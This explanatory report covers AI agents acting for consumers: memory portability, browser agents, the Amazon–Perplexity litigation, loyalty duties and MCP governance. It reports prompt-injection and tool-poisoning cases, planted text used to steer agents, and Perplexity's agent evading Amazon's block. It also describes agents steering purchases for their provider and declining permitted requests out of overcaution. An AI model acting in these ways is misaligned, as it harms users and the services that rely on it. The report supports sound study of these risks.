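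Several groups have built parts of such a system, though none has become a common standard:

- Shah and colleagues have a working prototype of the Human Context Protocol, and the Stanford lab is working with Consumer Reports on a reference version.
- Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues, at the software company MacPaw, published a file format for memories in July 2026. It keeps a record of deletions, so that importing an old copy can't restore what the user erased. MacPaw wrote both existing implementations, and the only product using the format is its own.
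- The project behind *Protocols and Power* has a prototype that combines the histories of more than 12 programming agents in one searchable index. It can only read memories so far. The project is seeking $30,000 on Manifund, a funding site, to develop it and draft a specification, and lists resistance from vendors as a leading risk.

These formats don't by themselves settle who may add a memory. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly proposes that agents suggest entries for the user to accept or reject, and that each entry record who wrote it. A planted recommendation would then appear as a suggestion with a visible source. The essay's author had not yet seen a product that recorded which entries an agent had written or changed.

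### Privacy and security objections

A complete, portable memory is also a valuable target for attackers. New America warns that when memory spans many services, a weakness in one can expose information from the others. If a shared memory contains a planted recommendation or an outdated medical record, every connected assistant may use it, whereas today it would affect only one.

Privacy law fits this arrangement poorly. It generally relies on people consenting to a particular use of their data and on companies collecting only what that use requires. New America points out that one request to an agent can trigger actions at dozens of services the user never sees, and that an agent combines data in ways nobody specified beforehand. A traveller who approves "travel planning" on a consent form learns little about which hotels will receive which data.

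Keeping the memory on the user's own device avoids a central store, and MacPaw's format works without a server, but the user has more to manage. The O'Reilly essay describes keeping personal notes first on a laptop, where a phone couldn't reach them, and then on a private web server, whose owner had to handle security and backups. The notes finally moved to Apple's iCloud, with the option of exporting everything as plain text. Most people would probably make a similar compromise, which would leave a large technology company holding their memory.

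A user can revoke an assistant's access to the store, but that doesn't erase copies the host has already made. And if the agent mentions the traveller's pay rise in a `notes` field, Tejo Stays receives that information wherever the memory is stored. Portable memory therefore still needs a filter on outgoing tool calls, like the one Fu and Fu tested.

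## Services that refuse agents, and agents that read the website instead

Tejo Stays doesn't have to run an MCP server, and if it does, it can leave out whatever it likes. But an agent can also open the company's website in a browser, read the page a person would see and click through the booking. Several companies now build agents that do this. Some services, most prominently Amazon, have tried to keep these agents out with technical barriers and lawsuits.

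### Two ways into a service

Tejo Stays' website has to persuade people, who want photos, reviews and booking terms before they pay. An agent using a browser might therefore find Casa Graça's cancellation fee on the hotel's page even though the tool result omits it. The agent still has to open the right link, and it may have to load many pages to cover 40 hotels, whereas a single tool call could return all 40 with every field filled in. A site can also show agents a different page from the one people see.

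An agent usually needs more steps to use a website than to call a service's tools. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant takes a screenshot of the page, sends it to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Suppose, for illustration, that a booking takes 12 such steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. It would complete 0.98¹², or 78%, of bookings without a mistake, compared with 96% if each booking took two tool calls with the same success rate. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, but they may also make new ones when a site's redesign moves the buttons.

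A browser agent in a signed-in account can usually do anything the customer can, while an MCP server can offer a search tool without a purchase tool. Both routes expose the model to hostile text. In an October letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) cited press coverage of security audits by Guardio and by Brave, which makes a rival browser. According to that coverage, Perplexity's Comet browser would read an obvious phishing email, visit the malicious site and ask the user for bank login details. Through the browser agent's screenshots, the agent's company can also see pages that only the customer and the shop would otherwise see. Chen reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (2026) that Perplexity faces a class action over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works.

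The biggest difference is who controls the selection. Tejo Stays can put a sponsored hotel at the top of its page, but it can't make a browser agent mention that hotel to the traveller. It keeps some influence, because models respond to a page's layout and labels, as they did to the "Overall Pick" badge in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. The company that runs the agent gains the rest of the control, since its software selects which hotels the traveller sees.

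### Why platforms have reason to resist

In *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that this shift gives the largest platforms a strong reason to work against outside agents. They define a superplatform as the main gateway through which people reach other companies' information or services, such as Google in search and Amazon in shopping. They draw on gatekeeping theory, which studies the power of whoever decides what passes through a channel. A superplatform decides what its users see, including the advertisements, and it alone records how they respond. Lin and colleagues put Google's 2024 advertising revenue at $264 billion.

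Both powers depend on people looking at the platform's own pages. An agent looking for a quiet hotel can skip the sponsored listings. The platform also learns less about its customers, because it sees the agent's clicks but not what the person considered and rejected. Lin and colleagues argue that advertisers could in time stop paying the platform and pay the agent's company instead.

Some invented numbers show when refusing agents makes sense. Suppose Tejo Stays earns €12 in commission per booking and €0.40 in advertising per human visit, and 10% of human visitors book. A human visit is then worth 0.10 × €12 + €0.40 = €1.60. If agents book on 12% of their visits but ignore the advertising, an agent's visit is worth 0.12 × €12 = €1.44. Blocking agents then pays only if no more than 10% of their users go to Alfama Rooms instead of visiting Tejo Stays themselves, because 0.9 × €1.60 is also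 €1.44. Without advertising, a human visit would be worth only €1.20, and Tejo Stays would earn more by admitting agents even if it had no competitors. Refusing agents therefore makes the most sense for a platform with a lot of advertising income and customers who have few alternatives.

Lin and colleagues consider three ways a platform can respond to outside agents. First, it can build its own agent, but Amazon's agent only shops and Uber's only hails rides, while a traveller may want a car that meets their flight and takes them to their hotel. Second, it can charge steep fees for its programming interfaces, as X and Reddit have done. This deters agents that use those interfaces but not agents that read the screen. Third, it can make the screen-reading agents perform worse.

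Lin and colleagues predict that platforms would find it hard to disrupt outside agents. A platform can't inspect an outside agent's model and often can't tell an agent from a person, so it would have to show the same interference to everyone without people noticing. It might alter a background image, or plant text in a product description or user agreement, to make agents click in circles or steer them towards a promoted product. But interference subtle enough to escape human notice may not affect many agents. Lin and colleagues present this as a forecast, not advice, and call such disruption possible but not inevitable.

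Lin and colleagues argue that the large amount of data platforms hold about their customers only delays the problem agents pose for them, since an agent that works across shopping, travel and food delivery will collect data that no single platform has.

That reply also supports Lin and colleagues' warning about the companies that run the agents. A company whose agent picks hotels decides what the user sees and records the response, so it gains the two powers the platform loses. Lin and colleagues conclude that neither side should be presumed to represent the user. They would judge an agent by whether users can inspect how it routes and ranks options, and a platform by whether its restrictions are narrowly aimed at demonstrable risks to security, privacy or reliability. They also ask whether users can easily switch agents and take their data with them.

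### Platforms that let agents in

Many services have opened to agents. Shopify and Walmart joined Google's shopping protocol, and Slack, GitHub and hundreds of others offer MCP servers. Most of these services fit the argument, because they earn mainly from sales or subscriptions and lose little when an agent brings in a sale. Google is harder to explain, since it is one of Lin and colleagues' examples of a superplatform. However, its protocol is for buying from merchants, not for reading Google's search results, so Google gives up little of its position between users and sellers.

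Lin and colleagues accept that both sides can gain, for instance if an agent finds a product and the platform handles the payment for a share of the revenue. But they argue that companies that cooperate on delivery can still compete over ranking and the customer relationship. Some services are open to agents, so "compelled" seems too strong a word for platforms in general. The word is more plausible for Amazon, which sells advertising in its own store. Even Amazon doesn't object to every outside agent, and Customer Experience Dive read Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity as a sign that the company wants to work with outside agents on its own terms.

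### Amazon's complaint and the injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's web requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. PPC Land reported in *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that its complaint alleges Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier within 24 hours. This suggests that a platform can detect an agent that reads its website, but that the agent's developer may be able to evade detection with an update.

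Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on November 4, 2025. It wanted Perplexity to disclose when its agent was in the store and to respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent did in customers' accounts. In its complaint, Amazon compared Perplexity to a trespasser who uses code instead of a lockpick (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025). Perplexity responded that users had the right to choose their own assistants and that Amazon was more interested in serving them ads (Sriram and Nair, Reuters, 2025). Amazon disputed this and said its concern was a "degraded shopping experience" (FindLaw), though it could have had both motives.

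Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law of 1986. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary ban while the case continued. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity accessed password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. On this view, customers can't let an agent into their own accounts if the shop objects. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, so it never forced Perplexity's Comet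 off Amazon, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The appeals court's decision

The case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Tung added that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", according to a report on Stockopedia.

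On August 4, the court lifted the injunction. It began with the CFAA's wording, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That means a person or a company, and the court held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", in a passage that McCarthy quotes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The remaining question was whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, access means entering a computer system or a part of one, so the answer depended on which machines had communicated with Amazon's:

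```text
user's browser        ->  Amazon's servers       request for a page
Amazon's servers      ->  user's browser         the page
user's browser        ->  Perplexity's servers   a screenshot
Perplexity's servers  ->  user's browser         what to click next
user's browser        ->  Amazon's servers       the click
```

In this sequence, Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, but never contact Amazon's servers. The court held that this does not amount to entering Amazon's servers, and that the user had accessed the site with the Assistant's help. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the court found the clearest account of the sequence in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others.

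Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the same court held a company liable for causing Facebook's site to send messages. The judges said that the earlier decision was mainly about authorization and had assumed access without much analysis. They also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, about a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, but neither developer's servers contacted the platform's.

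The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose people to criminal liability for using an AI browser. The California law may define access more broadly, but the part Amazon relied on applies only to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, so the California claim failed for the same reason.

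This reasoning depends more on the path the data takes than on who makes the decisions. Perplexity's servers determined how to navigate the store, and Amazon argued that this made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. The court did not choose between these arguments. Its approach gives developers a fairly clear rule to design around, but the rule could treat two agents differently even if they behave identically for the user.

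Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### What the court left open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far, and they limited their holding to the meaning of "access" and to Comet's use of Amazon's site. The law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists the questions they did not reach, including whether Perplexity lacked authorization, whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss, and whether a developer could be liable for its agent under tort law. WSGR's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*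 (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to address agents under the CFAA. Other circuits can decide differently.

Ropes & Gray expects that the result may be different if Perplexity runs its Comet browser in its own data centre instead of on the customer's laptop. The clicks could be the same, but Perplexity's computers would contact Amazon's directly. The court also declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a site. These questions affect many agents, because a host that fetches web pages from its own servers makes the kind of direct contact that Comet avoided.

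**Contract terms.** The court confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. LinkedIn successfully used such terms against hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA in 2022, but the district court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. To make the same argument against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that its terms bind Perplexity as well as the customers who accepted them.

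The customers may be easier to sue. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, points out that Amazon might bring claims against users if they are the ones accessing the site. He says people could face serious liability if they don't check every site's terms before sending an agent there, but that websites also need some legal way to keep out hostile traffic.

The court did not order Amazon to admit any agent. Shops can still detect and block agents, limit how fast they load pages, or require them to identify themselves. Ropes & Gray advises businesses to strengthen these measures. Because the judges did not rule on authorization, they also didn't decide the legal consequences if a developer deliberately gets around a barrier.

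### Amazon's block on Muse

Ten days after the court refused to reconsider, Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up stating that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which they had agreed. Amazon's refusal was open, unlike the hidden interference that Lin and colleagues predicted. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

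On September 21, the day after the block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The August decision depended on those servers having no direct contact with Amazon's, so new evidence on that point could change the outcome even under the court's reasoning.

Amazon's reasons for blocking Muse only partly meet Lin and colleagues' standard for platforms. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, scrapes account data and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Those would be real security and privacy risks, and investigators could check for them. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without using their shopping history, which may harm Amazon more than its customers.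 Amazon's own shopping assistant, which carries sponsored prompts, remains in the store. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so admitting Muse would give another advertising company some of Amazon's control over what shoppers see.

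## Whose interests the agent serves

Amazon and Meta both sell advertising, so a shopper who picks either company's assistant is relying on a business that may earn more from some purchases than from others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The price is within the user's limit, so the user has no reason to suspect that a cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty that agency law imposes on people who act for others.

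### The argument against platform agents

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that agents like this will become the norm unless developers and governments intervene. They call them platform agents, meaning agents that a platform company controls and designs to act in its own interests. Their argument has four premises:

1. People will do most of what they now do online through one general-purpose agent.
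2. Companies that run platforms, or want to, will control most of these agents.
3. Those companies will have their agents favour the company when its interests and the user's differ.
4. An agent gives a company more power over a user than a website or an app does.

Kapoor and colleagues expect separate agents for email, groceries and investments to merge into one "digital concierge", but this has not happened yet. ChatGPT's connections to other services support that forecast, though most of the tool downloads that Stein counted were for software work.

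The evidence for platform control is stronger. Platform companies already have the users, whose feedback and working habits help train better agents. They have spent billions on models and want a return, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. Challengers often want to become dominant platforms themselves. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues named OpenAI as a company with such ambitions, and it has since started selling advertising and deciding which plugins its users can find.

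The third premise is partly true by definition, since an agent that didn't serve the company's interests wouldn't count as a platform agent. Its importance depends on how many real agents fit the description. A host funded by subscriptions loses money if users leave, which gives it some reason to be loyal to them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that platform agents and loyal ones are two ends of a range, and most current hosts probably fall between them.

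They support the last premise by comparing agents with today's targeted advertising. Advertising systems predict behaviour from statistics on billions of people, which can shift a whole population slightly but usually has little effect on any one person. An agent that has handled someone's messages and purchases for years could tailor its influence to that person. The headphone experiment by Alavi and Nozari makes this plausible, since a model could estimate a buyer's limit from one conversation.

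The same knowledge locks users in, as Moure and colleagues also argue, and a platform can strengthen the lock-in by making its services work best with its own agent. Users who delegate also stop doing their own checks. Someone who books through Airbnb can arrange a second stay directly with the owner, but may never learn who the owner is if an agent handles everything.

### What an advocate would do

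Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build agent advocates, which represent only the users who operate them. An advocate could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the company behind it couldn't collect the data. It could read a platform's pages and pass on the content without the advertisements or tracking. It could also combine feeds from several social networks, or run a group chat across different messaging services, so that the user would lose less by leaving one of them.

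In the Lisbon search, the traveller's advocate could negotiate directly with an agent for Casa Graça. The two would still need some service to find each other, but the advocate could watch that service for unfair treatment and switch to another. More speculatively, the advocate could read a paid article, decide whether it was worth the price and, if not, provably delete it, so the publisher would lose nothing.

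Running an agent privately protects the user's data but doesn't make the agent's choices neutral. A model biased by training toward a famous brand will still have that bias when it runs on the user's laptop.

Advocates would need help to compete, and Kapoor and colleagues ask for three kinds.

**Models and computing power.** A small company could build an advocate on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the supplier might later change its strategy. Platform companies that release open models can forbid uses that threaten their revenue. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democratic governments to fund public models. They also want governments to fund affordable computing power, because they expect strong agents to need more than personal devices can provide for some time. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models, so advocates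 would still depend on suppliers that Kapoor and colleagues consider unreliable.

Under the proposed protocols, agents would carry credentials that identify their abilities, their tools and someone who can answer for them. Clearinghouses, modelled on the systems behind card payments, would monitor transactions between agents for fraud, collusion and prompt injection. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would have only one function. But a clearinghouse that every agent has to use could exclude some agents.

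**Market rules.** Competition authorities would stop platforms from blocking agents on their websites, and might require them to provide programming interfaces for authorised agents. Users would also have the right to move their data to another provider.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, would turn much of this last request into law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require large platforms to admit registered agents on the same terms as their users, and would give those agents duties that users can't waive.

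### Who pays for a loyal agent

An advocate has running costs and can't cover them with advertising or commissions without creating the conflict it is meant to avoid. Suppose it charges $5 a month, or $60 a year, and each steered purchase costs a user $25, as in the example above. The advocate saves the user money if it prevents at least three such purchases a year. Someone who shops less often would do better with a free agent that steers. Even frequent shoppers may choose the free agent, because their bank statement shows the subscription but not what steering costs them.

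The AI AGENT Act would push the market towards charging users. The June draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) lets providers charge a fee and bans them from using the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such duties to favour subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. Some people who now use a free agent might then have none, unless somebody subsidised it.

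Paying for an agent doesn't by itself make it loyal. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found that none committed the provider to duties of loyalty. A paid plan generally buys more capacity under the same legal terms. Kapoor and colleagues admit that companies selling advocates would face the same temptations as other companies and might later switch to the platform model.

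### Wishes, interests and other people's claims

Loyalty is harder to define when what users ask for isn't good for them. Suppose the traveller tells the agent to book the cheapest room at once. Casa Graça costs €256 for two nights, with a €128 cancellation fee, and Hotel Rossio Sul costs €282 with no fee. If *p* is the chance that the trip falls through, the expected cost of Casa Graça minus that of Hotel Rossio Sul is

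128*p* − 26(1 − *p*) = 154*p* − 26

which is positive when *p* is above about 17%. An agent that has read the traveller's emails may know that the trip is in doubt. It can mention the fee and ask, which takes one sentence, but the traveller may still insist on Casa Graça.

Warner's draft doesn't settle what the agent should do in that case. It forbids an agent to act against the user's directions or in a way that will cause reasonably foreseeable harm. Users can't waive either duty, so the traveller's insistence might not protect the agent's provider. A regulator could resolve this by treating a clear warning as enough, at least for ordinary purchases.

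Greenwood's tests suggest that a model with strict duties may become too cautious. In the tests, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model worked under a contract that required it to carry out the user's requests, stay within its authority and avoid conflicts of interest. A second model judged 33 of GPT-4o-mini's 40 responses to consumer scenarios acceptable. In some of the failures, the agent declined requests as possibly outside its authority when it had permission to carry them out.

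Services have legitimate claims too. Agents use the services' computers, may expose them to fraud, and can take content that advertising pays for without showing the advertisements. An advocate might serve its user at the expense of hotels and other guests by reserving ten refundable rooms for one traveller and cancelling nine at the last minute. Advocates are also supposed to take revenue from platforms. If they do, they can't literally be a "pareto improvement", which is Kapoor and colleagues' description of them and means a change that benefits some people and harms nobody.

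The draft would give platforms some protection by letting them set security standards, refuse agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, and charge for heavy use, as long as the fee is proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. A platform that refused an agent under its security standards would have to report the refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the agent's provider could appeal. The draft doesn't specify whether platforms can count lost advertising revenue as a cost, which could matter more to Amazon than the cost of running its servers.

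Even a loyal agent can choose badly if a service misleads it. If Tejo Stays omits the cancellation fee, an advocate may recommend Casa Graça in good faith. The draft would require the care of an "ordinarily prudent person", which might include checking the hotel's own website but wouldn't include checking everything. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also leaves open who pays when an agent makes a purchase because of planted instructions.

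This is a serious problem for advocates built on open models. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, tool poisoning succeeded far more often against the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 than against the closed Claude Fable 5. An advocate that gives a stranger the contents of a mailbox does its user far more harm than a platform agent that overpays by $25 does. Public funding for open models would therefore have to cover resistance to attacks as well as general ability.

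### Comparing the safeguards

Users who stay with an ordinary host can still have some protection. The table compares five ways of holding the host to the user's side:

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would miss | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty of loyalty | Steering for the company's gain, if someone can prove it | Facts that a service withholds | For human agents; for AI agents, in proposals and model contracts |
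| Disclosure of payments | Commercial links behind a recommendation | Better offers the user never saw | Yes, under UK consumer law |
| Logs of what the host showed and removed | Offers and warnings that the host dropped | Offers no service sent; false entries | Proposed for the agent's actions only |
| Freedom to change hosts | Poor service that users can recognise | Hidden steering, or the same conduct at every host | Partly |
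| Tools the user chooses and describes | Sales language and unwanted tools | Skewed results and the host's own choices | For people with technical skill |

### A legal duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty has to fall on a company, because the law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. As Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain in *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a Stanford policy brief, an AI agent also has no assets to pay damages with. They doubt that courts would impose the duty on developers under existing agency law, which requires the user to have direct control over the agent's actions, so they want Congress to create the duty.

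Their version would require companies to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and would forbid steering that materially undermines the user's interests. Companies could use data from a task only for that task unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. Some high-stakes actions would need the user's explicit approval. The ban on steering would cover the $450 purchase in principle, but Genasci Smith and colleagues want to start with fields such as healthcare and finance, so shopping and hotel bookings might have to wait. One of their examples, though, is a travel agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel.

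The AI AGENT Act would apply to shopping sooner. In the June draft, its main rule against self-dealing forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software. This rule may not apply to a $450 purchase that benefits the software's provider rather than the software itself. A separate rule requiring an agent to meet the user's reasonable expectations would probably cover the purchase anyway. The draft holds the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations and counts each affected user separately when setting fines.

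The draft's definitions cover only agents that deal with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so an agent that used only small booking services might owe none of these duties. In July, the bill was pending before the Senate's commerce committee.

A company can also accept duties by contract, without a law. Greenwood points out that companies selling software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because this helps keep the firm's communications with clients legally privileged. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model could make similar promises to travellers, even if the model's developer makes none. Greenwood published a sample contract and a test for whether an agent follows it.

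The test gives little evidence so far about conflicts of interest. GPT-4o-mini passed every scenario that included a conflict check, but only three of the 47 scenarios included one. Showing that a written duty changes what an agent recommends would take many more such scenarios, with stronger models and larger incentives to breach that duty.

Greenwood did this work for Stanford's Loyal Agents initiative. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes the initiative as a joint project with Consumer Reports to build and test agents that act in the consumer's interest. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* also discusses the GliaNet Alliance's voluntary pledge for companies. Such pledges can help users identify companies willing to accept duties, but a company that profits from steering has little reason to sign. Greenwood notes that even Consumer Reports'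 user agreement denies any fiduciary relationship with its users.

### Disclosure of payments

British consumer law already requires some disclosure. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. In one of its examples, a comparison service whose agent finds the cheapest deals should clearly disclose how much of the market it searched, what data it used, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. A business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent, and it can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

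For the Lisbon search, a useful notice might read, "We searched one booking service, which pays us a commission." The traveller could then look elsewhere. A vague notice that some partners may pay the host would be much less useful. Neither notice would reveal that a better room existed.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to assess it and a real alternative. An agent makes this harder because it may act without asking for approval, and the user doesn't see the options it rejected. In the United States, the FTC's endorsement guidelines call for disclosing connections that could affect a recommendation's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should cover agents in theory, but don't know how regulators will enforce them.

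UK law goes beyond disclosure. A companion paper, the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), concludes that an agent that steers or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful. The $450 purchase could therefore be unlawful even without a special duty of loyalty. Enforcement still depends on someone finding out, and the paper lists audit logs among the safeguards for a shopping agent.

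### Logs of what the host showed and removed

A log can provide that evidence if it records the right things. Suppose Tejo Stays sends all 40 of its Lisbon hotels, but the host passes on only two:

```text
received    Tejo Stays: 40 hotels, with cancellation fees
passed on   2 hotels, without cancellation fees
payment     Tejo Stays pays the host 10% of each booking
shown       "Casa Graça is the cheapest option"
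action      booked Casa Graça, 2 nights, €256
```

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act requires real-time records of "actions taken on the user's behalf". That phrase clearly covers the last line but may not cover the others, which are the ones that would expose steering.

One traveller's log usually proves little, since there may be a good reason for any single choice. Steering is easier to detect across many users. Suppose an auditor collects cases where the agent chose between two equally good hotels and only one paid the host. A neutral agent would pick the paying hotel 50% of the time, and a biased one might pick it 60% of the time. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor would need about 194 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Someone who books two hotels a year would never collect enough, but a consumer group with logs from a few hundred volunteers could. This supports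 Genasci Smith and colleagues' view that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough, because individual losses are small and hard to see.

The host writes the log and can leave things out of it. Services could keep signed copies of what they sent, which an auditor could compare with the host's log. Neither record would contain a hotel that Tejo Stays never listed. Detailed logs would create another store of private data. The draft lets users have their records deleted, which protects their privacy but leaves less evidence for an audit.

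### Freedom to change hosts

If a host's agent becomes slow, expensive or full of advertisements, people can leave, and that threat can discipline the host without a regulator specifying how it should behave. MCP makes switching easier, although moving an agent's memory is still difficult. The CMA's paper warns that people could become locked in if they can't move their data, preferences and agent memory, and recommends open standards and data-sharing schemes.

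The AI AGENT Act addresses another barrier: a platform may work better with its own agent than with competing ones. Under the draft, a platform that connects its own agent to its services would have to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent interface, and couldn't change an interface to undermine them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and act as the user, which is how Perplexity's Comet entered Amazon's store.

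Competition is less effective against hidden steering. A user who paid $450 and was satisfied has no reason to switch, and one who does switch can't tell whether the new host is more loyal. Published audits would let users compare hosts on loyalty. Without them, hosts will compete mainly on speed, price and convenience, which users can judge for themselves.

### Tools chosen and described by users

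Lane (2026), in *Every MCP Server Bakes In the Provider's Motivations*, suggests that users should take more control over what enters the agent's context. A company decides which functions its server offers and how to describe them, and those decisions tend to reflect its business interests. For example, it may make a paid upgrade easier for the agent to reach than a free option.

Lane recommends taking only the functions a job needs and describing them in the user's own terms. The traveller could keep Tejo Stays' search tool, leave out its loyalty and upgrade tools, and replace the description with this:

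```text
Searches hotels on Tejo Stays, which earns commission on bookings.
Check the cancellation fee on the hotel's own website before recommending one.
```

This removes the service's praise and any hostile instructions in the old description. It also prompts the agent to look for a fact that the service tends to omit. But the results would still come from Tejo Stays, in an order it chose, and the host could still shorten them. The user would also have to keep the description accurate when the tool changed, since a mistake could make the agent call the tool incorrectly.

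Developers can do this now by placing their own server between the agent and the service. Most travellers can't, so somebody would have to do it for them. Lane proposes a neutral index of many providers' functions, from which users could assemble their own sets. Whoever ran the index would decide how to rank and describe its entries, which would give them some of the influence that services and hosts have now. A consumer organisation might be a better choice to run it than a company that sells placement.

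### Who governs MCP

Some of these safeguards, such as a standard record of what a host removed, could become part of MCP itself. The Agentic AI Foundation owns the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025), the foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but the MCP project keeps full control of its technical direction.

Companies pay for influence over the Agentic AI Foundation. Its eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stack reported that they paid $350,000 each and have seats on the governing board, while Gold members pay $200,000 and share seats. According to the foundation, each Platinum member also has a representative on the committee that reviews new projects. By February 2026 the foundation had 146 members and had appointed David Nalley of Amazon Web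 Services to chair its board (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

The rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) give authority to individuals and reserve no seats for companies. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and six other Core Maintainers vote with them on changes to the specification. The leads are David Soria Parra, who helped create MCP at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky, who joined Anthropic from Microsoft and became a lead in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The other Core Maintainers include employees of Anthropic, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. One of them, OpenAI's Nick Cooper, is also listed on the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page.

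The leads have a great deal of formal power. They hold the role for life, appoint and remove Core Maintainers, and choose a successor if a lead leaves. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve any such change (six of the eight, if the leads are counted), and a Linux Foundation company must also approve it. The leads therefore can't change the rules alone, although they could replace the Core Maintainers who vote.

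Other rules limit favouritism. Maintainers must put the project ahead of their employers, and the leads must explain their reasoning publicly. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules for contributors, a Core Maintainer settling a working group dispute can't share an employer or other organisational tie with either side. None of these rules gives users a representative. When the Core Maintainers choose new members, they consider whether the group reflects the breadth of MCP's adoption, including businesses that run it, but the rules don't mention consumers.

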